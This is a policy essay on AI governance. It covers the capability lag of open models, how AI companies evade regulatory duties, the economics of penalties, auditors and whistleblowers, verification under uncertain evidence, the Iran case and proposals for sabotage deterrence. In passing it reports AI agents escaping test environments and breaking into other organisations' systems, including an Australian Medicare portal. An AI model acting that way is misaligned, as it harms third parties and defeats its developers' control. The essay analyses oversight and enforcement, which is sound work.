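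AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be somewhat shorter than it estimated. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. AISI also warns that the result applies only to cyber capabilities and cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match the large advances of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. If the lag stayed the same, open models would have matched those advances between August and November.

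### Preparing before attackers catch up

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. Suppose a new model can find a certain set of flaws in important software, and defenders with early access fix 30 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After four months 24 per cent would be left, after seven months 8 per cent, and after ten months 3 per cent. Cutting the lag from ten months to four would therefore leave attackers more than eight times as many flaws to exploit.

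Tiered access is useful even if it fails later, because it gives defenders a head start on fixing software flaws. But the benefit depends on how quickly repairs reach users. A software company may fix a flaw within days, while a small hospital may take a year to install the update because it cannot easily take its equipment out of service. Publishing the repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Governments could use the head start to pay for updates at organizations like this and to help the volunteers who maintain widely used programs. Basic precautions, such as separate backups and networks that contain an intrusion, also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

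A few months may be enough to repair a program, but biological defences such as vaccine factories and trained hospital staff take longer to prepare, so governments cannot wait for a test to show that a model has become dangerous. Gronvall, in the article by 王, calls DNA screening only one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These measures would save lives in both attacks and natural outbreaks, and they don't depend on cooperation from foreign governments or careless suppliers.

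## How can regulators catch AI companies that evade their duties?

The law can reach AI companies, unlike many of the people who misuse their models. But regulators have difficulty getting the facts, because the company runs the tests, keeps the logs and often decides for itself whether a duty applies.

### How companies evade a duty

The simplest way for a company to evade its duties is to stay silent. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for the European Commission. In late August 2026, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had ignored its attempts at informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some may not have known about the duty, but a company hoping to avoid notice would behave the same way. Other companies report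 too late for the information to be of much use.

A company can also read a duty so narrowly that it no longer applies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and a developer could argue that a model still being tested is not yet on the market. That reading may be correct, in which case the problem is how the Act was drafted.

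Some companies submit a different version of a model for testing than the one they release. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the one released for download. LMArena said this was not what it expected of developers. Meta broke no law, but the same practice would mislead a regulator that tests only what a company sends.

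Withholding a product from a regulated market is harder to judge. Meta kept some of its image-reading Llama models out of the EU, citing uncertain regulation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, describes an employer that said it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Staying out of a jurisdiction is lawful, and it protects the people the law covers if the company really does stay out. It protects them less when the product is an open-weight model, because people can bring in copies from elsewhere.

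Companies can lawfully refuse to sign a voluntary code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still meet the legal duties behind the code, but the AI Office has to work out separately how each complies.

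### Volkswagen's test software

The best-documented case of gaming a test is that of Volkswagen, which sold about 11 million diesel cars between 2009 and 2015 with defeat devices, software that detected emissions tests. Laboratories ran these tests on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software detected the pattern from readings such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

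Official emissions tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments during ordinary driving. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

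In May 2014, the engineers published road test results that exposed the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair, but further tests by California showed that the repair did not solve the problem. Regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016, which led the company to admit the truth in September 2015.

An AI regulator could open accounts as an ordinary customer and compare the public model with the one the developer submitted. Suppose the submitted version refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the public version refuses 90 per cent. If inspectors send 200 such requests to each, they can expect about two failures from the first and 20 from the second, far too large a difference to be due to chance. The developer must not know which accounts belong to inspectors, but the identity checks that help keep out attackers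 also make undercover accounts harder to open. A law could solve this by allowing regulators to use cover identities.

### How often companies keep their promises

Few researchers have measured compliance with AI rules, and the two most careful studies count evidence of compliance rather than violations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, mostly in 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

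The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year later, got 13.3 per cent.

These scores can be too low, because a company may keep a promise without publishing the proof. This is especially likely for the security of model weights, where published details could help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security. The study gives the average score for it as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, and the individual company scores fit the lower figure. Scores can also be too high. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The scores are also not evidence that the promises changed anything. All 16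 companies published what their models can do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make precise promises that fit their business and that the public can check. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 promises, which included no way to check them. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its value depends on what the auditor may see and whether it may publish its findings.

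New York City's law on hiring software shows that even a legal duty can produce little disclosure. Since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias, publish the result and tell applicants about the software. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants.

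The 95 per cent of employers for whom the researchers found no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if it largely determines a decision, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor, and each employer judges for itself whether its software meets that test. Of 26 employers who replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is hiding something or has nothing to audit, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

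An employer with a bad audit may also save money by breaking the rule to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for each violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Nearly all the published audits showed selection rates for different groups that were close enough to pass a common American test for discrimination. Yet auditors told researchers that many products on the market fail that test, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

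New York City's enforcement did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement agency, which had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency also relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

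### What a violation costs

The laws in the table differ much more in their penalties than in what they ask companies to report.

| Place | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Document general-purpose models; assess and reduce severe risks from the most advanced | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
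| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York State, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, for employers | Do not use AI that discriminates; tell workers about its use | None | Damages after a complaint |
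| New York City, for employers | Audit hiring software and publish the result | None | Up to $1,500 per violation per day |

Illinois workers can bring complaints themselves, so enforcement depends less on how thoroughly an agency looks for violations. New York City's law gives applicants no right to sue.

The EU's powers over general-purpose models date from 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists them as evaluating models, restricting market access and imposing fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. Public reports up to early December mention no fine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said information requests always come first and formal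 investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

American authorities have reached a similar stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, and later ordered Anthropic executives to testify. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency has taken no formal action against either company. On the same day eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors, but their case concerns a finished consumer product rather than the duties in the table.

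Even the EU's maximum fine may be smaller than the gain from a violation. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million. If a new model would raise the company's revenue by 10 per cent, or $167 million a month, skipping required safety work to release it four months early would bring in an extra $667 million.

Running the model costs money, so suppose half of the extra revenue is profit. The gain is then $333 million, and a $600 million fine would deter the company if it were sure to have to pay. But no fine is certain, and the company keeps the gain even if it is fined, so the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of having to pay it. If that chance is 25 per cent, the fine must be more than $1.33 billion, over twice the legal maximum. The company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, every 26 minutes,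 so that fine deters it only through bad publicity or if the state can prove many separate violations.

The fixed minimum in the EU rule can make fines larger, relative to revenue, for small developers than for large ones. A company with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 30 per cent of its revenue.

An order to take a model off the market could hurt a large company more than a fine would. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects such orders to be the bigger risk. If the company in the example earned a quarter of its revenue in the EU, two months without sales there would cost it about $833 million. But the order would also deprive European businesses of a service they rely on, so the Commission may be reluctant to issue it.

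### Auditors and who pays them

Fines have legal limits, so regulators have to raise the chance of detection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute use and test results, because the EU's most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves.

Outside auditors can do some of this work, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central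 fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and their factories then polluted less.

The same arrangement could work for AI if developers paid into a fund and a regulator assigned the auditors. Independent auditors are hard to find, though, because few people outside the leading companies can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those people have worked for the companies or hope to. Checking an AI audit is also harder than checking a measurement of a chimney's emissions, because experts still disagree about how to measure many of AI's risks.

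Evaluators who work inside an AI company can see unreleased models, follow discussions about whether to delay a release and compare test results with logs from real use, while an auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to host such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Hungary has proposed that the EU involve outside evaluators in the laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

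Embedded evaluators may come to sympathise with the people they work beside, or avoid criticism that could lose them their access. American nuclear regulators, who have long dealt with this problem, station at least two inspectors at each power plant and move them after seven years at most. Plant owners pay for the inspectors through fees to the regulator but cannot choose or dismiss them. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's voluntary promise has much weaker protection.

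### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation before any auditor does. The AI Office has opened a channel where they can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Its ordinary complaints form requires a name and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. California's law forbids large developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers, and requires these developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

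Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who holds valuable shares in the company or needs a reference from it. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

Rewards can offset such losses. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. On those terms, an EU fine of $600 million would earn an informant at least $60 million. A $1 million penalty under California's law would yield $300,000 at most, which some AI researchers earn in a few months. Small fines therefore weaken detection as well as punishment. Large rewards can attract false or exaggerated reports, but a regulator pays only if the information leads to a penalty.

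### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A late report can leave the victim exposed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government. Until a system's operator knows about a break-in, it has no reason to close the gap, save logs it would normally delete, or check whether the intruder read or changed records.

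The European and American deadlines in the table would not solve this problem alone, because they concern reports to each government's own authorities. A better rule would also require the company to tell the affected organisation, wherever it is. Infobae reports that a US federal task force has ordered AI companies to give immediate notice of security incidents, after OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to do so in some cases.

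Most reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. That gives companies a reason not to look closely, and some may honestly not know. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some cases from the press. Reporting rules should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents and keep records, so that they cannot use poor monitoring as an excuse for a late report.

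The penalty for hiding an incident also has to be much larger than the cost of admitting it when exposure is unlikely. Suppose an incident will cost a company 50 in compensation and lost business if it comes out, and has a 20 per cent chance of coming out if the company keeps quiet. Keeping quiet then costs the company 10 on average, compared with 50 for admitting the incident. The extra penalty for concealment must exceed 200 to make admitting it cheaper. If auditors and whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 50 per cent, an extra penalty of just over 50 would be enough.

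### A pledge that depended on rivals

Companies break some promises openly because they decide they can no longer keep them. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

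Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others with weaker safeguards continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Gan's model describes the same prisoner's dilemma between states. The argument is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and gained trust from it.

Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so an exception for close competition removes the promise when it is needed. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that he understood the decision but worried that, without fixed limits, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new reports may give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but this will restrain a company only if someone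 can act on what the reports reveal.

California's law would not have prevented the change, because it lets a large developer rewrite its published framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. These rules deter secret violations and lies about compliance, but they also give companies a reason to make weaker, vaguer promises that are harder to break.

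If Anthropic's explanation is sincere, the company should accept a pause that also binds its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for slower development and proposed legislation. A regulator can test that position by setting the same minimum safeguards for every developer in its market. Anthropic could then no longer object that it would be stopping while its rivals in that market continued.

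## What should follow a detected or suspected violation?

Evidence of cheating is usually uncertain, so the parties to an agreement often have to respond before they know whether anyone has broken it. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, and forbidden work is happening at one of them. Their check detects a violation 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites. They can expect about 20 false alarms and will probably flag the real violation too, so a flagged site has only about a 4 per cent chance of being in violation.

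Suppose they then check the flagged sites a second time, with the same error rates. A site that fails both checks has a 67 per cent chance of being guilty, and one that also fails a third has a 99 per cent chance. But each extra check gives a guilty site another opportunity to pass, so the chance of catching it falls from 90 per cent with one check to 81 per cent with two and 73 per cent with three.

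These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes. If the first detects unusual heat and the second detects unusual power use, an innocent smelter will probably fail both. If half of the wrongly flagged sites also failed the second check, a site that failed both would have less than an 8 per cent chance of being guilty. The figures also depend on what inspectors already know. If a tip had put a site's chance of being guilty at 10 per cent, failing a single check would raise it to 83 per cent.

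### How much proof is enough?

The more harm a response would do if the suspicion were mistaken, the stronger the proof it requires. Suppose that stopping a violation is worth 50 and that a short-notice visit to an innocent site costs 1. A visit that would stop the violation is then worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt is above 2 per cent, so inspectors should visit every flagged site. If bombing an innocent site would do harm worth 450, an attack makes sense only when the chance of guilt is above 90 per cent. Courts similarly demand stronger proof to imprison someone than to award damages.

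Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in increasingly severe steps. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. They could then investigate the site more closely, for instance by checking a larger sample of its work. They could also get more detail from tests that normally show only whether a data centre complies. A more severe step would be to read the developer's code, though the code would then no longer be secret.

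In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation. This would stop a violation on those chips, but it would be expensive for an innocent owner and would not affect a hidden site.

A party might also commit many small violations, each too doubtful to punish. Baker and colleagues propose that enforcers then apply part of the penalty, or apply the full penalty with some probability. If the penalty for a proven violation is 100, the penalty for one that is 30 per cent likely might be 30, and ten of these would add up to 300. But this would sometimes penalise innocent parties, which may drive them out of an agreement they are free to leave.

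Even a proven violation does not show who ordered it. A forbidden data centre may belong to a company that has deceived its own government. Other states can tell that government what they have found and see whether it closes the site. If it refuses or delays without a good reason, they have much better grounds for holding it responsible.

### The false case against Iraq

In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Part of the case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, while experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. The case also relied on documents about a uranium purchase from Niger and on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

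On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 sites had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. He added that the Niger documents were not authentic. The invasion began 13 days later. American search teams then found no active weapons programmes, and the only chemical weapons they found dated from before 1991. Curveball later admitted that he had invented his story.

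A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American analysts had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit their belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. That belief influenced how they read each piece of evidence, so the pieces were much less independent than they looked. The governments also gave too little weight to inspections that found nothing. If a government puts the chance of a violation at 80 per cent and the check from the first example finds nothing, its estimate should fall to 29 per cent, and then to 4 per cent after a second, independent negative result.

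Iraq's earlier obstruction had made its denials hard to believe. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates one. Protecting the host's secrets makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, because innocent parties then have less reason to refuse. Suppose the chance of guilt is 10 per cent and a guilty state would refuse inspections 90 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 30 per cent of the time because it fears spies, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to 25 per cent. If inspections protected secrets well enough that only 2 per cent of innocent states refused, a refusal would raise it to 83 per cent.

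### Help or punishment?

Once a violation is certain, the parties still have to decide whether to help the offender or punish it. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly try to keep the treaties they sign. In their view, breaches usually come from unclear wording, a lack of money or staff, or the time it takes to change a country's practices. They recommended openness, help and a good way to settle disputes rather than sanctions, which they considered costly and rarely effective. Scholars call this view the managerial school.

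The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that the good record of compliance proves little. States may comply because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A deep agreement, one that requires a large change in behaviour, gives members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger punishment. This position is known as the enforcement school. A limit on AI training set far above any planned training run would have perfect compliance and no effect, so compliance rates alone cannot settle the dispute.

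For AI, the answer probably depends on which duty a state has broken. A ban on training more capable models is about as deep as a rule can be for a leading state, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument fits that case better. A small government that accepts a duty to supervise local companies may be unable to carry it out, and fining it would leave it with even less money for inspectors.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite combined persuasion and punishment in a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if the company does not cooperate, and can finally take away its licence. The severe penalties make persuasion more effective because the company knows what may follow. Suppose a letter costs 1, a prosecution costs 50, and a letter is enough to correct 80 of every 100 breaches. Prosecuting all 100 costs 5,000, while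 sending letters first and prosecuting the remaining 20 costs 1,100.

Under this approach, a deliberate cheat can use the early steps to gain time. If consultation takes one month, an inspection and its analysis take two, and sanctions take six to work, the whole process lasts nine months. In Gan's example of an AI pause, this process would fit within the 12-month response window at the start but not within the 5.7 months left after two years. As the window shrinks, the parties need to start several steps at once or require a precautionary shutdown while they investigate.

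### Comparing the responses

The times and costs in the table are rough, and they vary with the target.

| Response | Speed | Cost to those who use it | Can they reverse it? | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Days to weeks | Very low | Yes | The suspect, by giving evasive answers |
| Challenge inspection | Days to weeks | Low, but it may expose intelligence and invite a request in return | Yes, except for secrets that inspectors have seen | The suspect, by closing the gates; under some treaties, a vote of other members |
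| Loss of chip supply | Deliveries stop at once; the effect grows over years | Lost sales | Yes | Any country that makes essential parts and keeps selling |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Lost trade | Yes, though lifting them can be slow | For UN sanctions, any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Proportionate suspension of one's own limits | Weeks or months, if chips are available | The dangers that the limits were meant to reduce | Partly, since new knowledge remains | Nobody, if the state has enough chips |
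| Sabotage | Hours, after long preparation | Possible retaliation; the method may work only once | Sometimes | The target, by improving its security |
| Military force | Hours to weeks | Deaths and a possible war | No | A target strong enough to retaliate |

Cutting off a state's supply of new chips suits a slow violation. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, a state that held 10 per cent of it and received no more would hold 5 per cent after one year and 1.25 per cent after three. But the state could keep using the chips it had, so this would not stop a training run due to finish next month.

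A proportionate suspension would aim to remove the cheat's advantage. If a state trained a model with three times the permitted compute, the others might allow themselves models of the same size, still under inspection, until the violator complied again. Treaty law supports this in principle, because a serious breach can entitle other parties to suspend their own duties. But the remedy would make the world more dangerous, and in Gan's model the threat is not credible if racing would be worse for the victim than tolerating the breach.

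### Iran

With Iran, governments have tried nearly every response in the table. Iran has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

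Under a deal with six powers in 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock and accept wider inspections. In return, the powers lifted many sanctions. The deal lengthened the response window. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for a bomb, instead of two or three months.

The deal also included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If one of the powers complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

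The negotiators had prepared far less well for a breach by one of the powers. President Trump left the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Critics objected that some limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. The sanctions took away much of Iran's reward for complying, and it began to exceed the limits in 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent typical of weapons.

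A separate dispute concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect the traces are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003 (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate with the investigation. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day (Weiss, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined the attack. Inspectors have still not seen the plant.

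Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, shortly before their power to do so expired, and the UN sanctions on Iran returned in September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, but they refused to recognise it. Iran had also been under severe American sanctions for seven years, so the UN sanctions added limited pressure.

The IAEA's own procedure was even slower. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that under the agency's statute the board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, yet it put off the report three times. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was found non-compliant in June 2026 for refusing to admit inspectors to bombed sites. On 9 September 2026, the board finally voted 23 to three to report Iran. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*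 (2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, who called the resolution "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions.

By then a larger war had begun, with the United States and Israel attacking again on 28 February 2026 and killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that a ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz. In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Trump no longer considered a deal necessary.

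The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, and satellites can watch for repairs. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the plants. But the attacks also led Iran to shut out the agency's inspectors. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. In November 2026 Grossi wrote that the agency could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of its declared nuclear material.

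The missing material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. Inspectors normally check such material every month, but by December 2026 they had not seen it for nearly 18 months. The attacks reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but left other governments knowing much less about the uranium it already had.

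Iran's refusal is poor evidence of guilt here. Its officials say safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and they suspect an inspection would help the United States measure how well its weapons worked. They also complained that a $20 million US reward for information about the nuclear programme might tempt inspectors to spy. These may be excuses, but a government with nothing to hide would also hesitate to show its damaged sites to people whose findings could guide the next attack. A country that hosted AI inspectors would have the same worry if other governments had bombed data centres after earlier inspections.

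Supporters of the strikes can reply that inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating the uranium, and that Iran might have built a bomb by now without the strikes, though nobody can test the second claim. The 2015 deal was the most successful of the measures that inspectors could verify. It combined pressure with clear limits and a reward for keeping to them. Its collapse shows that a state must be able to trust that the reward will last if it complies.

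### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that considers the Security Council useless may prefer a response that needs nobody's permission. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task), rivals would threaten to disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

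They argue that a state with superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could match, or become able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could respond. No government could safely rely on a promise that this would never happen. Governments also have the means to intervene, because leading AI projects need huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Unlike a sanction, which makes a forbidden project more expensive, successful sabotage stops it at least for a while, whether or not its owner cares about the cost.

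Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts their proposal, so they want rules that make sabotage less dangerous. Under the proposal, states would discuss in advance which work they would not tolerate, start with mild interference, and let one another see enough to avoid mistaken attacks. The clearest case for intervention would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. The arrangement would only have to last some years, until states can build a more stable system with verification.

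*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists three precedents for sabotage: Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, though its programme had other serious problems. North Korea did build one, and Iran recovered from the cyberattacks and enriched more uranium than before. Sabotage may therefore delay a programme, but these cases give little reason to think it will persuade a government to stop.

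Critics doubt that states could agree on when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that AI lacks the clear red lines that helped nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold. That comparison is not very reassuring, because a blackout is sudden and obvious, while AI systems can take over research gradually. David Abecassis adds that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that better monitoring would let states choose an earlier line.

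Poor visibility is a more serious problem. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It could also miss a new algorithm that mattered more than the chips, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. Each side might then attack early for fear that the other was about to. The spying needed to prevent such mistakes could also be used to steal a rival's methods.

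Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right that ignorance makes any race dangerous. But a policy of attacking before a project succeeds requires governments to act on weaker evidence, so each false alarm is more likely to start a conflict. Their transparency proposals would help only if rivals accepted them before a crisis.

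The threat of sabotage may also give a state too little incentive to stop its project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping as it would if a rival sabotaged the project. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage would prevent it nine times out of ten. Trying is then worth 10 on average, minus the cost of the project, while stopping is worth nothing. The state will therefore try if the project costs less than 10.

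Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and leaves less money for research, and that a state that carried on regardless would face stronger measures. That could deter the state, but stronger measures also bring back the risk of war that limited sabotage was meant to avoid. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if governments already accept the reasoning behind it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would see sabotage of a data centre as an unprovoked attack. The paper also acknowledges that the risk of escalation rises in an AI race without MAIM.

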